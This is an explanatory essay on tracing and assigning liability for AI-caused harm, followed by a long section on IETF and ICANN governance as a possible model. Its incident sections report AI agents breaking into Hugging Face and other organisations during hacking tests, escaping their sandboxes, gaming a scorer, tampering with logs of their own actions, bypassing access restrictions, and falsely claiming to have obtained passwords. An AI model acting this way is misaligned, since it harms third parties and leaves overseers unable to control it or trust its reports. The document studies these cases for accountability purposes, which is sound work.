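| Which system acted? | Easy for the developer of a closed model, hard for others | Easy for the developer if it looks, hard for the victim | Clear from the start |
| Who was running it? | Hard, because the attacker hides | Easy after someone identifies the system | Clear from the start |
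| Did it cause the harm? | Usually clear | Usually clear | Hard |
| Who had a duty to prevent it? | The attacker; the developer's share is debatable | Hard, because nobody intended the harm | Debatable |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its staff spent about ten days working out what the users were doing, banned their accounts, and informed the targets and the authorities. In November the company said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

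The attackers got Claude to help by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The company also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

An organisation that discovers a break-in sees only what the attackers left on its own network, but Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions and see whom else they were attacking, so it could be almost certain which model had acted. Linking the accounts to a government was harder because users can lie about who they are, and required the same kind of inference as any other cyber attribution.

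Anthropic did not publish its evidence for that link. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their networks for the same attackers. Other specialists doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic said. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence.

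Anthropic may have named the right country, but the public had to take its word for it, much as it had to take the FBI's word about the Sony attack in 2014. The FBI's evidence came out four years later because prosecutors charged someone. A company that bans an account may never have to make its evidence public.

### Who knew what in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had meant to keep the test cut off from the internet. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

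| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
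| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and attributes it to an AI agent, without knowing whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own network, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
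| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

The public learned who was responsible five days after Hugging Face's announcement. By comparison, the FBI took 25 days to name North Korea in the Sony case, and American prosecutors took 32 months to charge Russian officers over the Winter Olympics attack. But this faster identification depended on OpenAI investigating itself. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but could not tell whether a closed or an open-weight model had taken them. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and the server name might eventually have led investigators to OpenAI.

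OpenAI also had the evidence for weeks before it understood it. The managers who handled the July alert did not know about the messages another team had noticed in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI's public account also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but didn't mention that the relevant alert had come three days after Hugging Face's announcement. A week later, outsiders still didn't know when OpenAI had realised its role, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

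The July statement also said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. But two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

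OpenAI gave the two groups about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Few victims of a cyberattack get such revealing evidence about their attacker. However, OpenAI asked the groups to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May and June and the company's own response.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations before publishing the report, and neither had noticed the access.

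These cases show most clearly how much tracing harm can depend on the developer. The victims did not know about the break-ins, so without Anthropic's search nobody would have asked who was responsible.

Anthropic's own search initially missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

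It is less obvious who was running the models. Anthropic supplied them and told them they had no internet access. Its testing partner, Irregular, had built the test environment, which did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to fix a problem but doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame. A government can be in the same position, since Britain's AISI has reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

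In October Anthropic described a milder set of cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal effects. It notified each agency but withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

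The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

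Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, somewhat longer than the two-month delay that the authorities criticised in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The remedy depends on how much of this time Anthropic spent unaware of the tip, which better monitoring would shorten, and how much it spent deciding what to do, which only a deadline for notifying victims would shorten.

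### A chatbot's part in a suicide

Two American teenagers who died by suicide, in 2024 and 2025, had formed intense attachments to chatbots and told them about their suicidal thoughts. Their families blame the chatbots, and the cases led to lawsuits against the companies (Carro and Lagnado, 2026, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*). Identifying the product and the company behind it requires no forensics, but it is difficult to determine whether the deaths would have happened without the chatbots, a question lawyers call "but-for" causation.

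Statistics may not settle this even if they show that a product is dangerous. Suppose that in a large group of teenagers, 10 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 12 would with it. The chatbot then accounts for two of the 12 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular death is about one in six. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so on these figures alone every family would lose, even though the chatbot caused two of the deaths. It would have to more than double the number of deaths before a family could win on statistics alone.

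The calculation also assumes that the chatbot never saves anyone. If it talked three of the original 10 people out of suicide, it must have caused five of the 12 deaths.

Transcripts show a court what was said in the particular case, which is better evidence than an average. A conversation in which a chatbot discouraged a teenager from confiding in their parents is much stronger evidence that it contributed to the harm than one in which it kept urging them to get help. The family may be able to read the conversation on the teenager's phone, so the company controls less of the evidence than in the hacking cases. But the family can't see whether the company's own tests had revealed the danger, which matters a great deal for deciding who had a duty to prevent it.

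### Whom the law holds responsible

Someone who wants compensation has to find a person or a company to sue. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on liability for AI harm under the private law of England and Wales. According to the summary in *AI liability enters the real world*, by the British law firm Penningtons, an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. The taskforce thinks existing law can generally decide which person or company is liable. Businesses that deal with each other will mostly divide the risk by contract. Where there is no contract, such as when a developer's AI agent damages a stranger's computers, the victim would often have to sue for negligence.

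To win a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and as a result caused harm that it could have foreseen. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its human employees had broken into Hugging Face. An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Weil says in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the law does not yet treat AI agents the same way. Extending the rule to them would be a form of strict liability. The rule would need some adjustment, because it applies only when the employee has done something wrong, and many wrongs depend on what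 a person knew or intended. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah doubts that courts are ready to find a state of mind in anything that isn't human.

The same problem makes a criminal case against the developer unlikely to succeed. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington says that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as going ahead while "substantially certain the crime would occur." This is stricter than the more common definition of recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a serious risk. The security specialist Marcus Hutchins similarly says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

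A civil claim would have better prospects. In a negligence case, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in May, let the test continue after the alert in June, and resumed it two days after finding a compromised service in July. OpenAI could answer that nobody had seen agents act on this scale before. Later defendants will find that harder to argue. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes Calo as saying that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

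No court will decide the matter soon, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not sue for the time being. He had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also determines what a victim has to find out. All the evidence in the negligence argument above comes from OpenAI's own publications. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents did the damage and how much it cost, and the missed alerts would hardly matter. This is a strong argument for strict liability when the developer has nearly all the evidence about its own carelessness.

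Apart from the unfairness of making a careful company pay for an accident it couldn't have prevented, the main argument against strict liability is that it discourages honesty. If Anthropic had been certain to owe damages to organisations that had not noticed a break-in, it would have had more reason not to look for one. Negligence liability has the same effect to a lesser extent, because a company that thinks it behaved reasonably can hope to win. Strict liability would therefore need a penalty for concealment clearly larger than the damages a company avoids by keeping quiet.

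### Whom ordinary people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so it is useful to know how people judge cases involving an AI. Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the outcome, how much it deserved blame and how well it could have foreseen what happened. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

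The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. These are the average ratings:

| Story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

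The ratings changed greatly when the AI chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made hardly any further difference. In the third experiment, the human and the AI swapped roles. A person who hacked the banks on an AI's instructions got higher ratings than the AI, even when the AI had specified the hacking. People seem to regard an AI that follows orders as closer to a tool, but think a human in the same position could have refused.

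The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer discovered during testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the security tests, and the user asked only for money. Participants rated the developer about 78 for causation in the first version and about 82 in the second. The AI's rating in the second version was 73, which was not significantly different from the developer's in statistical terms. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but barely affected those of the AI.

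People put much of the blame on the AI, which can't pay compensation. They are evidently also willing to hold the developer responsible, even though the developer is further from the damage. A user facing a lawsuit would have good reason to draw attention to what the developer did.

The study measured opinions about one fictional crime, not verdicts, and Carro and Lagnado warn that the results may not hold in other settings. The stories told participants exactly what everyone had done, whereas a real jury would first have to learn whether the developer had tested the model and what the tests had found. The stories also differ from the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI was both developer and user and had nobody else to share the blame with.

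### Silent developers and open-weight models

In most cyber cases, the attacker tries to destroy or hide the evidence. In the AI cases of 2026, the company responsible had the best evidence and published much of it. But a developer may fail to look, as OpenAI did, or search in the wrong place, as Anthropic did at first. It also has an interest in how the incident is described.

If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face would still have had its logs, the server name and the help of the police. Investigators could have traced the server and asked a court to order OpenAI to hand over its records. But investigators need a suspect to do this, and the organisations that Claude broke into did not even know they were victims, so silence would probably have prevented those break-ins from being traced.

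American law may not close this gap soon. Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face case when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, although the bill was drafted before the intrusion became public. It would require large developers to report certain serious events, such as those causing ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the requirement covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during such testing, so the bill as drafted would not have required either company to report those intrusions.

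With an open-weight model, the developer has no logs to disclose. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running on someone's private copy of a Chinese model, the model's developer could not have helped investigators. They would have had to rely on servers, reused code and informants, possibly with fewer clues than usual, since agents don't leave a pattern of working hours. The best alternative source may be the cloud provider. Running hundreds of agents takes a lot of chips, and the provider knows who paid for them, although it may not know what they were used for. An attacker that owns enough hardware, such as a government, doesn't need a cloud provider.

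Open-weight models can also help with tracing. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and did in hours what it says would usually take days.

### Identifiers and logs

An agent identifier is a label that shows a website it is dealing with an AI agent and whom to contact about it. The company running the agent would attach a cryptographic signature to each request so nobody else could forge the label. If something went wrong, the website could send the label back to that company, which would look up the customer or test behind the request. The website would not have to know the customer's name.

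Identifiers would have worked well in Philadelphia. The police site could have set aside forms from labelled agents, or the police could have called Anthropic the same day instead of hearing from Anthropic 81 days later. Identifiers would have been less reliable in the Hugging Face case, because the agents sent some of their traffic through accounts on other services, where a label could easily have been lost. Still, the name of OpenAI's server survived in the evidence, which suggests labels added by the network rather than the agent might sometimes survive too.

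Someone using an agent for crime would leave off its identifying label, and nobody could make every user of an open-weight model add one. Websites could block unlabelled agents, but they would first have to distinguish them from people, and requiring every visitor to prove they are human makes anonymous browsing harder. Labels are therefore most useful for tracing accidents caused by companies that want to behave well.

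Mandatory logs would help in more of these cases if developers kept them on systems that the agents can't write to. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had run a large project to tamper with the records of their own actions.

Companies would also have to keep test logs long enough. Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August, so if a rule had let it delete the logs after six months, it might have already destroyed the evidence. Someone then has to read them. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. This is probably the only practical way to read so many, but it meant that Anthropic's model was checking for misconduct by Anthropic's models. An outside group with access to the same logs could check a sample with different tools.

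Keeping every customer's conversations for years would seriously threaten privacy, especially when people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts. A logging rule could start with developers' internal tests. These contain much less about private lives, and they led to the break-ins at Hugging Face and the four organisations that Claude entered.

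## What the authority of the IETF and ICANN rests on

Labels for AI agents would work only if competing companies agreed on a format and used it. The internet's technical organizations have solved this kind of problem many times. Neither the IETF nor ICANN has the powers of a government, yet billions of devices follow the IETF's standards and nearly every network relies on ICANN's list of top-level domains, such as .com and .org.

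The IETF and ICANN get this cooperation in different ways. Companies follow IETF standards because they want their products to work with everyone else's. ICANN keeps a list that is useful only if everyone shares it, and companies that want a place on it have to sign a contract.

### From a draft to an Internet Standard

Suppose an engineer at a router company thinks of a better way for networks to exchange routing information. She writes it up as an Internet-Draft and posts it on the IETF's website, which anyone may do. The IETF has no members, but more than 7,000 people a year write documents, join its mailing lists or attend its meetings. Employers pay many of them to take part, although the IETF treats them all as individuals under its rules.

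If her idea attracts interest, a working group adopts the draft. The group does its official work on a public mailing list, where people criticise the draft and propose changes. When the group is satisfied, it recommends the draft to the IETF's senior managers, the Internet Engineering Steering Group. They invite comments from anyone for at least two weeks and then decide whether to approve it. If they do, the IETF publishes it as a Proposed Standard, and companies can start building products from it.

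*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, requires a design to have at least two independent implementations that work together and are in widespread use before it can reach the higher level of Internet Standard. This requirement also tests the design's specification, because if two teams can build compatible products from it, the text is probably clear and complete.

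IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the example of a group choosing between two designs. One participant objects that the favoured design is clumsy and the other more elegant. Someone answers that the group already has a lot of working code for the clumsy one, and that an untested design might not work with existing equipment. If the group has seriously considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees. The objector can appeal but, unlike a state in the UN cyber talks, can't block the decision alone.

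IETF chairs are not supposed to decide by counting votes. The IETF has no members, so nobody can say who has a vote, and a company could fill a mailing list with its own staff. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to get a sense of opinion without a count. Five people can in principle prevail over a hundred if all of the hundred's technical objections have been answered. This process depends heavily on the chair's judgement, and Resnick admitted in 2014 that groups were often letting the majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

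"Running code" means that working software counts for more than a theoretical design. Engineers who disagree about whether something will work can often build it and find out. Diplomats have no comparable way to settle an argument about a cyber norm.

### Why companies follow voluntary standards

Publishing a standard obliges nobody to use it. IETF participants tell newcomers who expect enforcement that "there are no standards police", a stock reply that Nottingham (2024) took as his title.

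Suppose a company released a web browser with its own incompatible method of making encrypted connections. Websites could not process the browser's requests, so pages would fail to load. The company would immediately start losing users to competitors, even if no regulator noticed what it had done.

This pressure exists only once many others use the standard. Nottingham writes that for every successful standards document, hundreds never caught on. He considers this an advantage, because the IETF can keep its process fairly light if a bad standard will go unused. If adoption were compulsory, companies and governments would fight much harder to control what the IETF wrote.

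The pressure is also weak when the harm from not complying falls on someone else. Since 2000 the IETF has recommended that networks block outgoing traffic with a forged sender address, which attackers use to hide the source of a flood of traffic. A network that ignores this advice still connects normally, and the victim of the attack is on another network. Some networks still don't block such traffic. Companies therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to make their equipment compatible than to protect people on other networks.

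### Why the domain name system has a single root

When someone types in www.example.org, a computer called a resolver, often run by their internet provider, looks up the numerical address. If it has no stored answer, it sends a request to a root server, which returns a list of the servers responsible for .org. It then sends a request to one of those about example.org, and so on until it has the address. The root zone is the list at the top of this system, which contains every top-level domain and the servers responsible for it.

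Suppose two organisations published rival root zones and gave .africa to different companies. Two people could click on the same link and reach different websites, depending on which root zone their resolvers used. A resolver accepts the first answer it gets, so the system can't detect the conflict or choose between the answers. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that advises on the internet's overall design, therefore insisted that the root must have one maintainer, calling this "a technical requirement, not a policy choice" (IAB, 2000).

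The argument establishes that someone must keep a single list, but not that it should be ICANN. Whoever runs a resolver chooses which root servers to trust. Alternative roots existed in 2000, and anyone can start another, but most people can't reach a name that is listed only in an alternative root. Operators use ICANN's list because almost everyone else does, so a rival would have to persuade a large share of them to switch at about the same time.

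ICANN has bargaining power because a company that wants to run a new top-level domain needs an entry in the root zone, and must sign a contract with ICANN to get one. Such companies are called registries. Registrars, which sell individual names to the public, also have contracts with ICANN. When ICANN adopts a policy, such as one on disputes over trademarked names, the contracts oblige these companies to follow it. A registry that seriously breaks its contract can lose its top-level domain.

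National domains such as .fr are mostly outside this system of contracts. ICANN takes their two-letter codes from an international standard, so it does not have to decide what counts as a country.

Separate groups within ICANN develop policy for general domains, national domains and numerical addresses. Governments have only an advisory committee, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. ICANN's board can reject the committee's advice but has to give reasons.

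The arrangements for publishing the root zone are informal. The American company Verisign produces the file under an agreement with ICANN, and twelve organisations, including Verisign, run the root servers. The arrangement dates from the late 1980s, when Jon Postel, the engineer who managed the internet's names and numbers, worked with a few willing organisations without contracts or payment. In *The Governance of the Root of the DNS*, Huston (2025) writes that operators still cover their own costs and that there is no procedure for adding or removing one. He would prefer resolvers to download the whole root zone and check its digital signature, so it would not matter where a copy came from. That would make the twelve operators less important, but the internet would still depend on whoever edits the root zone.

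### How the American government let go

The IETF's document series began in 1969 as part of ARPANET, a Defense Department research network. The department also funded Postel's work on names and numbers. Few people outside research had a stake in either at the time. By the time companies were fighting over valuable domain names, engineers had been running the system for years. Milton Mueller, a historian of ICANN, adds in a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024) that domain names were a new resource and that only one national government had authority over them.

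In 1997 the Clinton administration proposed that the private sector run the domain name system, and ICANN was founded the next year as a non-profit corporation in California. The Commerce Department kept control of the root zone through a contract with ICANN. The department planned to give up that control by 30 September 2000 but kept it for another 16 years.

ICANN was unstable for much of that time. In 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. At a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005, many governments objected that a private corporation was making public policy and that one country supervised it. The United States would not give up its role. According to Huston's *Internet Governance* (2025), the summit put off a decision and set up the Internet Governance Forum to continue the discussion.

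At the UN, the United States opposed government control of the internet while holding a form of control that no other government had. This position became harder to defend in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance of the internet. In early 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its oversight of ICANN, and it did so in October 2016, despite opposition from Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. Groups of ICANN's participants gained the power to remove directors and reject budgets. ICANN is still subject to American law because it is a California corporation.

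This history is only partly a success for self-government by engineers. For its first 18 years, ICANN had the support of the world's most powerful government. Huston describes how the United States led a coalition, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU, that kept the management of names and addresses away from the UN's telecommunications agency. ICANN's participants kept a troubled organisation going, but they might not have had the chance without that protection.

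### IPv6, a finished standard that took decades to spread

Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address. The older addressing standard, IPv4, provides about 4.3 billion of them, which is too few. The IETF published the first complete specification of its successor, IPv6, in December 1998. IPv6 provides vastly more addresses, but devices that use only IPv6 can't communicate directly with devices that use only IPv4.

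Huston (2025) writes in *What's going on with IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the transition to IPv6 could take more than five years. He now projects that it will take until 2045.

An internet provider that switched entirely to IPv6 in 2000 would have cut its customers off from almost every website. Running both systems would have cost more and given customers almost nothing new to visit, and the provider would still have needed IPv4 addresses for as long as important websites used only IPv4. Website owners had a similar reason to wait, since nearly all their visitors could already reach them over IPv4. Everyone would have benefited if everyone moved, but whoever moved first would have paid for it years before getting much in return.

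The wish to connect with others, which makes companies follow most successful standards, therefore kept them on the old one. IPv6 also did little that IPv4 couldn't do apart from supplying more addresses, as Huston argues in APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024). (APNIC distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

Providers also found ways to make the old addresses last. Address translation lets many devices share one public IPv4 address, and organisations with spare addresses sell them. ARIN's *Economic Factors Affecting IPv6 Deployment* (2019) reports that a study sponsored by ICANN concluded that IPv4 and IPv6 were competing standards, so "migration" was the wrong word.

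The OECD reports that IPv6 carried about 3.5 percent of worldwide traffic by some measures in April 2014, more than 15 years after the standard's publication. By Google's measurements, the share of its users connecting over IPv6 first reached half in April 2026. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 42 percent, weighting each country by its number of internet users. The share of traffic can be lower still. Bush's *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026) cites a large exchange in Seattle where IPv6 accounted for only about 10 percent.

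Much of the growth in IPv6 use came from networks with less invested in IPv4. Reliance Jio, a newer Indian mobile company, built its network mainly around IPv6 because that was cheaper. The scarcity of IPv4 addresses has also begun to cost users money. In 2024, Amazon started charging its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each IPv4 address, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services*. That is about $44 a year per address, enough to give an engineer with thousands of servers a reason to reconsider using IPv4.

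APNIC rejects the charge that IPv6 has failed. It argues that providers had invested heavily in IPv4 and sensibly wanted to use what they had paid for, and that nobody runs the internet as a command economy. This is a fair defence of the providers, but it also shows that the IETF can't order networks to adopt its standards. The Defense Department had been able to impose IPv4 by requiring computers on ARPANET to switch to the new protocols on 1 January 1983. By 1998 there were far too many independent networks for anyone to give such an order.

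### Who decides at ICANN

IETF and ICANN governance is usually called "multistakeholder", meaning that governments, companies, engineers and users all take part. Mueller thinks the word is more misleading than helpful. ICANN's founders talked about privatisation, and its supporters adopted "multistakeholder" only during the UN summit, when they needed a term that would appeal to governments and campaign groups. The word doesn't suit the IETF either, because participants there represent only themselves. His main complaint is that an organisation can invite many people to take part without saying who makes the decisions. At ICANN, private participants decide and governments advise. Mueller supports this arrangement and wants ICANN's defenders to describe it openly.

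He is right that inviting people differs from giving them power, but Chatham House notes that changes to ICANN's bylaws have gradually strengthened the role of governments. It considers the differences in status mostly "more problematic in concept than in practice".

Lu Heng, whose company trades in IPv4 addresses, makes a different criticism of the multistakeholder model in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*. One ICANN meeting had 2,195 attendees, but its sessions averaged only 47 people in the room. A committee of 15 represents the world's individual internet users. Lu argues that such groups can offer advice but have no mandate to make binding decisions. Pari Esfandiari replies in the comments that legitimacy also depends on accountability, transparency and fair procedures. Lu has a commercial interest in weaker control over addresses, but the attendance figures still show how few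 people follow decisions that affect nearly everyone online.

Low attendance makes it easier for the domain industry to dominate. The industry has a strong reason to attend, and its fees provide most of ICANN's income. Chatham House finds that ICANN's ways of asserting the public interest against self-interested participants are poorly developed.

A dispute over the root servers shows how this can happen. In February 2026 a working group agreed on a plan for a council to oversee them. The twelve operators would have half of its 24 votes and the registries the other half, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. Governments and ordinary users would have none. Verisign, which operates two root servers and the .com registry, could be represented in both groups. In October the IAB objected that the council could not hold the operators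 to account, and asked for more groups to have votes and for an independent panel to hear appeals. ICANN's board was still considering the plan later that month.

The operators can reasonably claim a large say, since they provide the service at their own expense and nobody can force them to continue. But it is hard to see why registries should fill every other seat on the council. The IAB's public objection is at least evidence that others do challenge the industry.

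### What a successful complaint against ICANN achieves

Someone who believes ICANN has broken its bylaws can take the case to an independent review panel. Since ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains in 2012, applicants and others have brought more than a dozen such cases. The harshest account of these cases is CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, by Sophia Bekele, whose company applied for .africa.

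- **.africa.** The panel found that ICANN's board had violated the bylaws, but Bekele's company did not get the domain. When it went to court, a judge blocked the claim because its lawyers had told the panel that it had no other forum.
- **.inc, .llc and .llp.** The applicant won, and the panel ordered ICANN to pay $235,000 in fees. ICANN still rejected the applications.
- **.persiangulf.** The case ended in January 2026, after 11 years, when it emerged that the company bringing it had been dissolved in 2018.

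Bekele concludes that the system gives people a hearing without a remedy. She was a party to one of these disputes and chose the cases that support her argument. The system can also be defended on principle, because a panel that finds a flaw in how ICANN made a decision has not shown that the complainant deserved the domain. Courts reviewing government decisions often send them back for the same reason. That defense is weaker if reconsideration takes years and seldom changes the result. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* raises the same problem for applicants in the 2026 round, who have expanded review procedures but no assurance of a better remedy.

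Bekele was responding to Charles Mok, a former chair of one of ICANN's regional user groups. Mok replied that civil society's role at ICANN is imperfect, and that he might call it decorative on his most cynical days, but that it has existed from the beginning.

### What neither body governs

ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate content. It helps people find websites but has no general power to prohibit them from inciting violence or selling counterfeit medicine. The IETF can design an encrypted connection but can't make a company fix its software or a government stop hacking. Huston describes today's internet as a toxic place that shelters criminals and hostile states. Strong encryption protects users from surveillance but makes some crimes harder to investigate.

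Critics who call this a failure of internet governance are asking the two bodies to do a different job. People who disagree about censorship can still agree that a domain name should lead to the same place everywhere. That agreement might not survive if ICANN also had to decide which websites to remove. Mueller thinks that taking on wider problems would probably ruin the work these bodies already do.

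Governments are increasingly making security rules, including for the technical stewards. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, attempts to regulate root servers, registries and registrars. An American law on reporting cyber incidents would originally have covered several of the same organisations, but ICANN asked for an exemption, and according to Mueller, American officials apparently received the request favourably. ICANN argues that dozens of countries can't each make their own rules for one global system of names. That is true of the list of names, but less obviously true of the security of the companies that run it.

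## Why no such body exists for frontier AI

A developer can build and sell a frontier model without anyone else's cooperation. The model needs no unique name or number from a central list, and it works just as well if every rival model is built differently. A body governing frontier AI would therefore lack both sources of authority that internet governance relies on. A company that ignores an AI safety standard stays connected to its customers, and there is no central list to remove it from.

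Chris McElroy, who has taken part in several internet governance working groups, observes in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that AI has no root. He asks whether technical governance is even relevant if OpenAI, Google and Meta don't need common standards to function. Mark Datysgeld replies in the comments that nobody is likely to create such a root, because people can copy an open-weight model, retrain it and run it independently of whoever makes the rules.

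### Why safety standards don't spread like technical ones

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $20 million in testing and delayed sales, and prevents an expected $200 million of damage. If the developer would have borne only $5 million of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, adopting the measure leaves it $15 million worse off, although the world as a whole gains $180 million.

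The developer has no more reason to adopt the measure when its rivals do. It may even gain more by holding out, since it can then release its model sooner than they can. Compatibility standards create the opposite incentive, because each website that adopts an encryption standard makes it harder for a browser maker to do without it. But the IETF has the same trouble as AI when the benefit goes to strangers, as with networks that fail to block forged sender addresses.

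Developers have a commercial reason to prevent some harms, because a business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files. But the market gives much less protection to a hospital that someone attacks with a developer's model. Acosta reports in *Governing advanced AI in practice* that Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, at a 2025 panel on governing advanced AI, named competitive pressure to put innovation ahead of safety as one of three main obstacles.

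Safety is also harder to demonstrate than compatibility, which engineers can check by connecting two products. A model can pass every available test and still do something dangerous in a situation nobody tested. McElroy asks whether engineers can govern AI by "running code" when the code can cause immediate harm.

### What the internet had at the start

In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok explains the history through a Chinese saying about the right time, the right place and the right people. The time was when a research network was being commercialised. The place was the United States, whose government wanted to hand over the administration of names and addresses. The people were the engineers who had spent years arguing on mailing lists about how to run them.

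Mok adds two conditions about the resource itself. Domain names have to be unique, and the companies that sell them pay fees that support ICANN and its open meetings. An AI steward would have no equivalent income, so it would probably depend on governments or on the companies whose models it examined.

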